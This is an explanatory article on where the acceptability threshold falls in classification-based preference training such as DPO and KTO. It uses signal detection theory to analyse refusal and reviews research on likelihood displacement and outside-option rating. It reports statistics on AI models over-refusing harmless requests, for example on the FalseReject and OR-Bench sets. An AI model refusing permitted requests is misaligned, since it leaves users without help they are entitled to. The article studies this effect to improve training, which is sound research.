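# Where the acceptability threshold sits in classification-based preference training

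## Background: training on feedback, and two ways to get refusal wrong

Preference training is the stage of building an AI assistant in which developers adjust a language model using people's judgements of its outputs. Some methods treat this as classification: they take outputs that people have marked acceptable or unacceptable and adjust the model until a score computed from its own probabilities separates the two groups. The classifier has a threshold, a score above which an output counts as acceptable. The finished assistant also has something like a threshold, since it answers some requests and refuses others. The two thresholds are different, and it isn't obvious how the first affects the second.

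### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a very large body of text to give high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the tokens before it. The resulting model can continue any document, but it may continue a question with more questions from the same exam instead of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning makes answers more likely by training the model in the same way on a much smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses.

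The next stage is training on feedback. A person either picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt or labels a single output as desirable (thumbs-up) or undesirable (thumbs-down). For years the methods that worked best needed comparisons, which are scarce and expensive to collect. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, showed that single labels could be enough. They split each comparison into one desirable and one undesirable example, discarded the pairing, and trained models of 1 to 30 billion parameters that matched or beat models trained on the intact pairs.

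The older way to use comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fit a separate reward model, which predicts how much people would like an output. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn high reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Without the penalty, training may increase reward at the expense of things like grammatical text. RLHF therefore uses two copies of the language model: the policy, which training changes, and the reference model, which stays frozen so that developers can measure the drift. RLHF is often unstable, and it is slow because the policy has to generate new outputs throughout training. These problems gave researchers a reason to look for alternatives.

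### The implicit reward

The way around is a piece of algebra. Write x for the prompt, y for the output, r* for the true reward and β for the strength of the drift penalty. The policy that does best on the RLHF objective then has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r*(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

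β · log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = r*(x, y) − β · log Z(x)

The left-hand side can be computed without a reward model, using only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the same output. For any policy, this quantity is called the implicit reward. It is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. For the best policy, it equals the true reward apart from a shift that depends only on the prompt.

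Suppose the reference model gives a reply a probability of one in a million, which is not unusual for a long reply because so many are possible. After some training, the policy gives it four in a million. The ratio is 4, its natural logarithm is about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the implicit reward is about 0.139. If training has halved the probability of a second reply, that reply's implicit reward is 0.1 × log(0.5), or about −0.069. A reply whose probability has not changed has an implicit reward of exactly zero.

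The first reply has a positive score, but its probability is still only four in a million. An implicit reward measures change from the reference model, not how likely the policy is to produce the output.

### What makes a loss classification-based

Logistic regression is the standard statistical tool for predicting a yes-or-no label. It computes a score for each case and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. The result is the estimated probability of a "yes". Training adjusts whatever produces the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

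A preference-training loss (the quantity that training reduces) is classification-based when it does this, or something closely related, with the implicit reward as the score. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known example for comparisons, uses the difference between two implicit rewards as its score. For the two replies above, the difference is 0.208 and σ(0.208) is 0.55, so if a person preferred the first reply, the policy gives that preference a probability of 55%. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.59. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is 0.69.

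With single labels, there is no second output whose implicit reward can be subtracted, so the loss has to compare the implicit reward with some other value. That value sets the loss boundary, the implicit reward at which the loss treats an output as exactly between acceptable and unacceptable. Methods put this boundary in different places, and some also depart from strict logistic regression. For instance, the method Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed keeps the sigmoid but not the logarithm.

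This training doesn't need to treat refusal separately, because "I can't help with that" is an output like any other. It may get a thumbs-up after a request for nerve gas and a thumbs-down after a request for a soup recipe. Anything the model learns about which requests to refuse comes from these labels on its outputs.

### Two errors, four outcomes

One user asks how to kill a process that has frozen a laptop, which sounds violent but is harmless. Another asks how to kill a business partner and make it look like an accident. A model over-refuses if it refuses the first request and under-refuses if it answers the second.

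XSTest is a widely used test set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes it as pairing safe prompts that contain alarming words with unsafe counterparts, to test whether a system responds to the intent or to the keyword.

The vocabulary for sorting the results comes from signal detection theory, which deals with decisions made on uncertain evidence. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the theory to refusal by treating an unsafe request as the signal and an explicit refusal as the response "signal present". That yields four outcomes:

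| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Hit | Miss (under-refusal) |
| Harmless request | False alarm (over-refusal) | Correct answer |

The last cell is usually called a "correct rejection", because the detector rightly rejects the idea that a signal is present. "Correct answer" is less confusing here, since the model in that cell answers the user's request. The hit rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

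Both rates are necessary because a model can eliminate misses by refusing everything, or false alarms by refusing nothing.

Models have some ability to tell the two kinds of request apart before feedback training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) includes a run of XSTest on Olmo-3-7B-Base, an open model without the later assistant training. The experimenters formatted each prompt as a turn in a dialogue and sampled eight continuations. The model refused 56.3% of the time on the unsafe prompts and 5.5% of the time on the safe ones. So feedback training moves or sharpens a rough line between answering and refusing that the model already has.

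A response that doesn't refuse may still be harmless, because a model can ramble, misunderstand, or talk about the topic without giving anything dangerous away. The Olmo experiment scores refusal and harm separately for this reason, while the signal detection study counts everything short of an explicit refusal as a non-refusal. Hit rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

### How often current models refuse

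The broadest recent refusal figures come from Jordan (2026), *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, which collected refusals to test whether a persuasion technique works on AI models. In August 2026, Jordan gave 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six commercial models, once each. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models, both from companies other than the tested model's maker, labelled it as one. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused on five of the sets. The first three contain prompts that the sets' makers classed as harmless, and the last two contain harmful prompts.

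| Test set | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.6 sol | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (safe prompts) | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 32.8 | 25.9 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 6.2 |
| FalseReject | 45.2 | 36.7 | 27.1 | 15.2 | 26.3 | 15.7 |
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 97.8 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 94.9 | 82.1 | 80.8 |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 98.4 | 94.2 | 91.6 | 82.2 | 71.2 | 59.7 |

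XSTest is close to useless for comparing these models. It has 250 safe prompts, so a score of 0.4% is one refusal, and the worst score in the row is only seven refusals. FalseReject still distinguishes the models, with scores from 15.2% to 45.2%.

FalseReject draws more refusals than XSTest partly because of how it was built. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to write prompts that look dangerous but aren't and a second to criticise them, and kept a prompt only if at least one model from a pool refused it. For the test set, human annotators picked the prompts that seemed sensitive but that a model could answer safely given enough context. In the paper's comparison, a fixed group of models refused an average of 40.5% of FalseReject and 12.1% of XSTest. Jordan's six models average about 28% and 1%. The two groups of models differ, so this is only a loose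 comparison, but refusals have clearly come closer to zero on the older test, which leaves it less room to measure improvement.

I would be wrong to read 45% as the chance that Haiku 4.5 turns away an ordinary user.

The prompts are in the set because some model refused them, and many are borderline enough that reasonable people could dispute the "harmless" label. The choice of prompts greatly affects the measured refusal rate. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the technical report published with the model in July 2026), the model refused 0.09% of Anthropic's own benign requests, which cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. In Jordan's screen, the same model refused 15.7% of the FalseReject prompts.

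In the harmful rows, Opus 5 appears lax because it refused only 59.7% of HarmBench prompts. But a separate classifier run by the provider stopped another 34.6% before the model could finish a reply, so the two layers together stopped about 94%. The classifier also caused most of the over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, blocking 17.4% of prompts while the model itself refused 6.2%. Preference training acts on the model, so the relevant figure here is the model's own written refusals, not a total that includes the classifier's blocks.

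The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Over the whole screen, searching for stock refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a rate of 32.8%, while the judges gave it 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. For Opus 5, the phrase search gave a rate that was too low, 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%. When the judges agreed with each other, they matched a human reader 91% of the time, and most of their errors were replies that they called refusals and the human did not.

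With those cautions in mind, the models in the table that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Haiku 4.5 refuses the most on both FalseReject and HarmBench, GPT-5 mini is second on both, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is third on both. Gemini 3 Flash is the exception, with the fewest refusals on FalseReject and a middling rate on HarmBench.

The two rates can also rise together within one model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 compares the bare model with the same model under the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) of its claude.ai product. The system prompt raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response from 94.67% to 99.53%, but it also raised over-refusal from 0% to 0.34%. This was a good tradeoff on the test prompts, and it involved no retraining.

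Training can likewise make a model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, in tests on Anthropic's coding tool, and that it also over-refused more often. A model's developers choose the loss, the mix of harmful and harmless requests in the data, and the weight of each kind of label. Which of those choices determine the threshold at which the model refuses?

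## Telling harmful from harmless, and deciding when to refuse

A model can start refusing more harmful requests because it has become better at recognising them or because it now refuses on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two changes. Engineers developed the theory in the early 1950s for signals in noisy channels, and psychologists adopted it for experiments on hearing and sight. Green and Swets collected the early work in a 1966 textbook.

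### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory assumes that everything a decision maker knows about a case can be summarized by one number, the strength of the evidence. For refusal, that number is how harmful a request looks. Landy notes in the textbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* that in a brain the number may be spread over many neurons. A language model needn't represent it in one place either.

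The evidence is ambiguous. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In its invented figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 5 rules the disease out and a reading of 45 confirms it, but a reading of 25 could come from a healthy or a diseased eye. A doctor who lowers the cut-off to catch more glaucoma will also send more healthy people for treatment.

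We can arrange requests along a horizontal line, from those that look innocent on the left to those that look dangerous on the right. Harmless requests form a bell curve over the left part of the line. Most sit near its peak, but the question about killing a frozen process is in the right-hand tail. Harmful requests form a second bell curve further to the right, with the well-disguised ones in its left-hand tail. The model refuses everything to the right of some cut-off. The hit rate is the share of the harmful curve beyond that cut-off, and the false alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve beyond it.

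In the simplest version of the theory, both curves are normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. The refusal criterion, c, is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c puts the cut-off on the harmless side of the midpoint, so the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

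### Computing d' and c

Both quantities follow from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate FA:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1.

An example in Wixted's encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (2026) shows why the calculation is worth doing. Two people take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. The first says "old" to 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and the second says it to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. They are about equally good at telling old faces from new ones, with a d' of about 2 for both, but the first is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%. Their accuracy differs because c is 0 for the first person and about −1 for the second, who says "old" on much weaker evidence. A language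 model could lose ten points of accuracy on a balanced safety test in the same way, without getting worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

For Olmo-3-7B-Base, the XSTest refusal rates of 56.3% and 5.5% give a d' of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7.

The formulas break down when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to add half a case to the counts, which treats a model that refused none of 250 safe prompts as if it had refused half of one. Near 0% or 100%, d' is also very sensitive to single cases. Going from one refusal in 250 safe prompts to two lowers d' by about 0.24 if the hit rate stays the same.

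### Where the cut-off should go

Suppose a request produces evidence x. Let C_refuse be the cost of a false refusal and C_answer the cost of a harmful answer, where each cost is how much worse the wrong response is than the right one. Refusing has the lower expected cost when:

P(harmless | x) · C_refuse < P(harmful | x) · C_answer

By Bayes' rule, each of these probabilities is proportional to the share of requests of that kind multiplied by the height of that kind's curve at x. Substituting and rearranging gives a rule, which is to refuse when:

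p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless) > k

k = (harmless share / harmful share) × (C_refuse / C_answer)

The left-hand side of the rule is the likelihood ratio, the height of the harmful curve at x divided by the height of the harmless curve at x. In the glaucoma illustration, the ratio is about 2 at a pressure of 30 and about ½ at a pressure of 20. Swets and colleagues credit the rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. Many texts write β for the threshold on this ratio, but β is also the standard symbol for the drift penalty in preference training, so k is less confusing here.

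For two normal curves of equal width, k translates directly into c. Put zero at the midpoint, so that the peaks lie at −d'/2 and +d'/2. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then:

−½(x − d'/2)² + ½(x + d'/2)² = d' · x

This exceeds ln(k) when x exceeds ln(k)/d', so the best criterion is:

c = ln(k) / d'

Landy measures the cut-off from the peak of the no-signal curve instead, which adds d'/2 to the formula but does not move the cut-off.

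The logarithm turns the product in k into a sum, so base rates and error costs shift the criterion independently and can shift it in opposite directions. Landy's example is airport baggage screening. Very few bags contain a bomb, which is a reason to demand strong evidence before opening a bag. But missing a bomb is much worse than annoying a passenger, which is a reason to accept weak evidence. The threshold has to account for both. Some philosophers want scientists to adjust their standards of evidence to the stakes of being wrong, and Kaivanto and Steel (2019) reply that the stakes can't set a threshold without base rates.

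Equivalently, the rule is to refuse when the probability of harm, given everything known about the request, is above C_refuse / (C_refuse + C_answer). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a false refusal, it is 10%. The base rate enters through the probability of harm, which can't be calculated without it.

### A worked example

Suppose a model with a d' of 2 receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. If the two errors are equally bad, k is 900/100 = 9, and the best criterion is ln(9)/2, or 1.10. The table compares the best criterion with a cut-off at the midpoint, both for this model and for one with a d' of 4.

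| d' | c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers per 1,000 requests | False refusals per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 16 | 143 |
| 2 | 1.10 (best for k = 9) | 46% | 1.8% | 54 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 2.3% | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.55 (best for k = 9) | 93% | 0.5% | 7 | 5 |

For the first model, setting the criterion at the midpoint produces 159 errors, whereas a model that never refused anything would make 100. Moving the criterion to 1.10 reduces the total to 70, but the model then answers more than half of the harmful requests.

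Few developers would accept that, because they don't regard the two errors as equally bad. If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a false refusal, this weighting exactly cancels the base rate, so k returns to 1 and the midpoint is the best place for the criterion. The errors at the midpoint are then equivalent to about 290 false refusals, compared with about 500 at the stricter criterion. So a model that refuses 16% of harmless requests may be badly or perfectly adjusted, depending on how much worse its developers think a harmful answer is than a false refusal.

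Criterion placement matters much less for the model with a d' of 4. When both kinds of error count equally, moving the criterion from the midpoint to its best position prevents roughly ten errors per 1,000 requests, compared with 89 for the weaker model. The best position is also closer to the midpoint, because ln(k) is divided by a larger d'.

### Telling a shifted criterion from better discrimination

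The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible criterion. It starts at the bottom left, where the model refuses nothing, and rises to the top right, where it refuses everything. Each value of d' has its own curve, and a higher d' brings the curve closer to the top left corner, where the model would refuse every harmful request and no harmless ones. Changing the criterion moves the model along its curve, and reaching a different curve requires a change in d'.

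The slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that cut-off, so the best operating point is where the slope equals k. According to Swets and colleagues, the thresholds that decision makers use have slopes between about 5 and 1/5. The k of 9 in the example sets a stricter threshold than any in that range.

The area under the curve measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request looks more harmful to the model than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 50% for a model that can't tell the two kinds apart at all, and about 92% when d' is 2.

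This gives a test for any intervention on a model, whether it is a different loss, a new training mixture or a new system prompt. If only the criterion has shifted, one error rate falls and the other rises: less under-refusal, more over-refusal, or the reverse. If both error rates fall, discrimination must have improved. (This holds exactly for curves of equal width, which real data may not have.)

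The test doesn't work in reverse, because discrimination can improve without both rates falling. In a mammography study that Swets and colleagues report, six general radiologists judged 118 cases unaided, then again months later with a checklist of visual features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. The area under their ROC curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false alarm rate of 20%, they would catch 80% of cancers instead of 67%. They could also keep catching 67% and cut the false alarm rate from 20% to 8%, or choose a point in between. A model that has improved in this way could refuse more harmless requests than before if its criterion has also dropped. To tell whether discrimination has improved in such a case, one has to compute d' or compare whole ROC curves.

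If training pushes a model towards the best criterion for its data, the formula for c also implies that a larger share of harmful requests or a larger penalty for harmful answers should lower the refusal criterion. The same change in either should move c less in a model with a higher d'. These effects would need to be tested with real training mixtures and reward values.

### Curves of different widths

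Harmful requests may well be more or less varied than harmless ones. The assumption that the two distributions have equal width often fails in other fields. Swets (1986) surveyed measured ROC curves and found that their slopes varied when both axes were in z units. Two normal distributions of equal width would always give a straight line with a slope of 1. If the widths differ, the slope is the harmless standard deviation divided by the harmful one.

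Calculating d' from a single pair of rates can mislead when the harmless and harmful curves have different widths. Suppose the harmless curve has a standard deviation of 1 and the harmful curve, with its peak 2 units to the right, has one of 1.5. A cut-off halfway between the peaks gives a false alarm rate of 16% and a hit rate of 75%, so the calculated d' is 1.67. Moving the cut-off to the harmful peak changes the rates to 2.3% and 50%, and d' rises to 2.0. Discrimination seems to have improved, but only the cut-off has changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the rates at several cut-offs and comparing the resulting curves, or by using a measure that doesn't assume equal widths, such as the area under the resulting curve.

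The likelihood-ratio rule still holds, because its derivation doesn't depend on the shape of the curves. But a single cut-off no longer works if the harmful curve is wider, because the two curves then cross twice, and evidence at the far left of the line is again more likely to come from a harmful request. Landy points out that the ideal decision maker then needs two cut-offs, and says "yes" above the higher one and below the lower one. A language model following this rule would refuse the requests that look most harmless as well as those that look most harmful.

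The evidence may not be graded. Some rival theories assume only two internal states, "detected" and "not detected", plus guessing, and so predict an ROC curve made of two straight lines. A model that reacted only to the presence of an alarming keyword would behave roughly this way.

### People shift their criteria too little

People who know the odds don't reliably find the best criterion, as given by the formula, but they tend to move in the right direction. In *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases in distinct cortical areas* (2025), volunteers tried to detect faint touches, and their criterion was 0.21 lower when experimenters told them that a touch was likely.

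More often, people shift their criterion too little. Layher, Dixit and Miller (2020), in *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?*, had 39 people take face-recognition tests on ten days over six weeks. Before each block, instructions gave the share of faces that participants had already seen, either 25% or 75%. The best criterion is ln(3)/d' for the 25% blocks and −ln(3)/d' for the 75% blocks, so the ideal shift is 2 · ln(3)/d'. When participants had studied each face five times, their average d' was 0.85, which makes the ideal shift about 2.6. They shifted by 1.35, about half of that. When they had seen each face only once, d' fell to 0.27 and the ideal shift grew to about 8, which in practice means giving the same answer throughout a block. They shifted by 1.20, so they hardly responded to their evidence becoming almost worthless.

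A separate group of 39 faced unequal payoffs instead of unequal base rates. They earned five cents for each correct response and lost ten cents for one kind of error but nothing for the other. The formula gives the same values of k for these payoffs, 3 and 1/3. This group shifted further, by about 2.0 on average. Layher and colleagues suspect that the money motivated some of them, since the first group earned a flat fee. Earlier research suggests the opposite pattern. Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, report that people come closer to the best criterion with unequal base rates than with unequal rewards. They add that animals can shift too far when rewards are unequal.

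Individuals also differed widely, and the differences were stable across sessions. Some of Layher's participants shifted almost ideally, and others didn't shift at all. In a later experiment with 172 people and similar payoffs, the average participant earned about a tenth less than an ideal shifter with the same d'. But one person with a d' of 0.52 who didn't shift earned $9.75, while another with a d' of only 0.36 who shifted a great deal earned $24.25.

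It is unclear why people don't move their threshold as far as would be optimal. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* (2015) summarises one account, in which they misjudge the base rates, the payoffs or how similar the two kinds of case are. Green and Swets suspected that a sense of responsibility was involved. A volunteer in a vision experiment may find it hard to believe that they should respond exactly as they would if they weren't looking at the screen.

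Signal detection theory doesn't explain how a decision maker arrives at a criterion, as Koß and colleagues note. Layher's participants had explicit instructions, but preference training works through labels, so a closer human parallel is a 2008 experiment by Han and Dobbins, which Layher and colleagues describe. Han and Dobbins secretly altered the feedback on a memory test so that it rewarded one kind of error. People who received positive feedback for false alarms gradually shifted to a lower criterion, and people who received it for misses gradually shifted to a higher one, without knowing that they had changed.

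## What comparisons and single labels say about acceptability

In preference training, any line between acceptable and unacceptable outputs has to come from the labels. Comparisons only rank outputs against each other, so they don't provide this line. It can come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, but its position then depends on who gave the marks, or on the rule that converted other feedback into marks.

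### Why comparisons have no zero point

Most methods that learn from comparisons rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers output y₁ to output y₂ for a prompt x:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same number to both leaves the probability unchanged, even if that number differs from prompt to prompt.

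Suppose a reward of zero means "barely acceptable". A model gives two bad answers to one prompt, with rewards of −3 and −4, and two good answers to another, with rewards of 4 and 3. The first answer's reward is higher by 1 in each pair, so raters prefer it 73% of the time in both. More comparisons of the same answers would never reveal which pair was bad.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same best policy under the RLHF objective. The best policy stays the same because a policy divides probability among the possible outputs for each prompt, and raising all their rewards equally doesn't change which division is best. Leaving this amount undetermined therefore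 doesn't interfere with DPO's goal, but it matters when someone wants to use the score to judge whether an output is acceptable.

The implicit reward is zero when the policy and the reference model give an answer the same probability, whether or not the answer is acceptable. Suppose the reference model gives each answer in the example a probability of 50%, and β is 1. The best policy then gives the first answer 73% and the second 27%, so their implicit rewards are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. These numbers are the same for both prompts, so the implicit reward is positive for the better of the two bad answers and negative for the worse of the two good ones.

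Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar describe another natural zero in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). If the winners and losers for a prompt come independently from two distributions, the Bradley–Terry model fits, and one valid score for an answer is the log of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. An answer scores above zero if it wins more often than it loses, so a mediocre answer can score above zero when it is compared with terrible ones.

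*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't determine the absolute level of quality, even when the reward model predicts both an answer's typical quality and how much judgements of it vary.

### What DPO classifies

For a prompt x with a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l, the DPO loss is:

L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

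Here π_θ is the policy, and training minimises the average of L over all the pairs. The term β · log Z(x) from the formula for the best policy cancels because it is the same for both outputs.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats preference training as classifying pairs of outputs. A pair's label is +1 if the first output won and −1 if the second did, and the sign of the reward difference is the prediction. DPO, SLiC and IPO all do this but use different penalties. DPO's logistic penalty always favors a wider reward gap between the two outputs, SLiC's stops doing so once the gap reaches a set size, and IPO's pushes the gap back down if it exceeds a target.

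In all three, the boundary lies where the two outputs have equal implicit rewards. DPO is a classifier whose threshold separates "the first output won" from "the second output won". Two equally good outputs fall exactly on that threshold, whether both are excellent or both are dreadful.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result about how people value outputs. They model a person's value for an output as σ(β(r − z₀)), where the reference point z₀ separates gains from losses. In Theorem 4.2, they show that with a fixed reference point, two equivalent rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best policy, but to different values. With β = 1 and z₀ = 0, the bad answer with a reward of −3 has a value of 0.05, and the good one with a reward of 4 has a value of 0.98.

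The theorem requires a fixed reference point. If a person's expectations shifted from prompt to prompt by the same amount as the rewards, the values wouldn't change. So comparisons lose information about acceptability only if acceptability means a standard that doesn't depend on which answers are being compared. Refusals require such a standard, because a recipe for nerve gas is unacceptable even if the other recipe is worse.

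### How both probabilities can fall

The DPO loss falls whenever the gap between the two implicit rewards widens, even if both rewards are falling. With β = 0.1, if training halves the probability of the preferred output and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth, the implicit rewards become −0.069 and −0.230. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, although the policy is now less likely to produce the output that raters preferred.

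*C2-DPO* (2025) traces this to an underspecified problem, whose zero-loss solutions include one in which both probabilities collapse to zero. Since probabilities sum to one, the lost probability has to go to other outputs. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that this probability moves towards outputs outside the training data, which the raters did not judge.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement and showed that it can reverse what a model was meant to learn. Their simplest experiment used a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

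Their explanation is that a model represents each possible word as a vector, and training pushes towards the preferred word's vector and away from the rejected one's. If the two vectors are similar, most of the push cancels. The remaining push can point in a direction that has little to do with the words' shared meaning, and any word whose vector lies in that direction becomes more likely.

For longer outputs, they derived a score for how similar a pair looks to the model:

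CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and the rejected output. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs, and the preferred outputs lost more probability in the groups with higher scores. An earlier suggestion, counting the characters that differ between the two outputs, predicted almost none of this loss.

They then tried to make two models refuse more. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench test set, sampled two replies to each from the model itself, and marked refusals as preferred to non-refusals. When both replies were refusals or both were non-refusals, a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO training instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. This happened even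 though no label preferred a non-refusal to a refusal.

The ties caused the drop in the refusal rate. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to a very similar one. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred output also prevented the drop, but it raised the refusal rate less than training on the selected pairs did.

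These figures describe small models from 2024, not current assistants. They cover only harmful prompts, so they give a hit rate without a false alarm rate. If Llama's sensitivity stayed the same, the drop corresponds to a rise of about 1.1 in its refusal criterion. But the model could just as well have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

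Researchers have since proposed several fixes. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) rewrites the DPO loss as two terms: one that uses the preferences, and a regulariser that doesn't use them and can therefore also cover many unlabelled outputs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. It proves a condition that any such penalty must meet to resist displacement, though meeting it may not be enough. Its new loss reduced displacement in experiments. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still lists pairs of similar answers as the main suspected cause, and notes that displacement is especially harmful in mathematics, where few answers are correct.

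None of these fixes provides a zero point for acceptability. A loss can keep the preferred output from becoming less likely, but that doesn't mean the output was good.

### Letting raters reject every answer

One remedy is to ask raters a different question. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an outside option, which lets a rater reject all the answers. They adapt a standard model of consumer choice, in which a shopper may also leave without buying. If R(x, y) is an answer's reward measured from the rejection threshold, the probabilities for two answers are:

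P(choose y₁) = exp(R₁) / (1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The 1 stands for the outside option, whose reward is zero by definition. An answer's reward is then the log-odds that a rater chooses it over rejecting everything, and a positive reward means the answer is acceptable.

Letting raters reject both answers distinguishes the two pairs that ordinary comparisons couldn't. Raters reject both answers about 94% of the time when the rewards are −3 and −4, but about 1% of the time when they are 4 and 3. In both cases, raters who pick an answer choose the first one 73% of the time.

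The extra question adds little work, and at least one public dataset already includes it. Raters for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark a pair as "Neither response is valid", but according to Rho and Lee, the dataset's makers used the label only to clean the data and discarded those pairs.

Whether zero marks the edge of acceptability depends on several assumptions. One is that a new answer takes choices from the other answers and the outside option in proportion to their existing shares. This assumption fails when answers are similar. Suppose raters accept a certain refusal half the time, so its reward is zero. If they are shown two nearly identical copies, raters who dislike one will dislike both, so they still reject everything half the time and choose each copy 25% of the time. The formula then gives each copy a reward of log(0.25/0.5), or −0.69, and a borderline refusal counts as unacceptable.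 Rho and Lee consider the assumption tolerable for their setting and say that correlated answers would need a richer model. Razin's data would be a hard case because most prompts have two refusals.

The threshold also depends on the prompt. Rho and Lee argue, plausibly, that people tolerate more errors in a poem than in an answer to a factual question. A reward of zero therefore doesn't represent the same quality on every prompt. Raters with low expectations of a model may also accept answers that others wouldn't.

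Developers must also keep the original proportions of choices and rejections in the data. Suppose raters reject both answers 20% of the time and choose each answer 40% of the time. A developer who resamples the data until rejections make up half of it shifts every reward by log(0.25/0.4) − log(0.5/0.2), or −1.39. An answer that raters chose four times as often as they rejected both would then have a reward of zero. Rho and Lee advise against any rebalancing, but a developer who knows the original proportions could also calculate the shift and subtract it.

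Rho and Lee's experiment tests little of this. They trained a reward model based on the very small language model Gemma-3-270M on movie reviews. A sentiment classifier served as the rater, with random noise of exactly the kind the formula assumes and the same rejection threshold for every prompt. Even so, a threshold of zero was too lenient for choosing among many outputs. Picking the highest-scoring of 32 candidates produced 210 false acceptances on 1,000 prompts, compared with 104 for a single candidate, because more candidates mean more chances for a bad one to score well by luck. Rho and Lee cut the number to 63 by generating 16 candidates at a time and requiring a score of about 0.6 after the first batch and 0.75 after the second.

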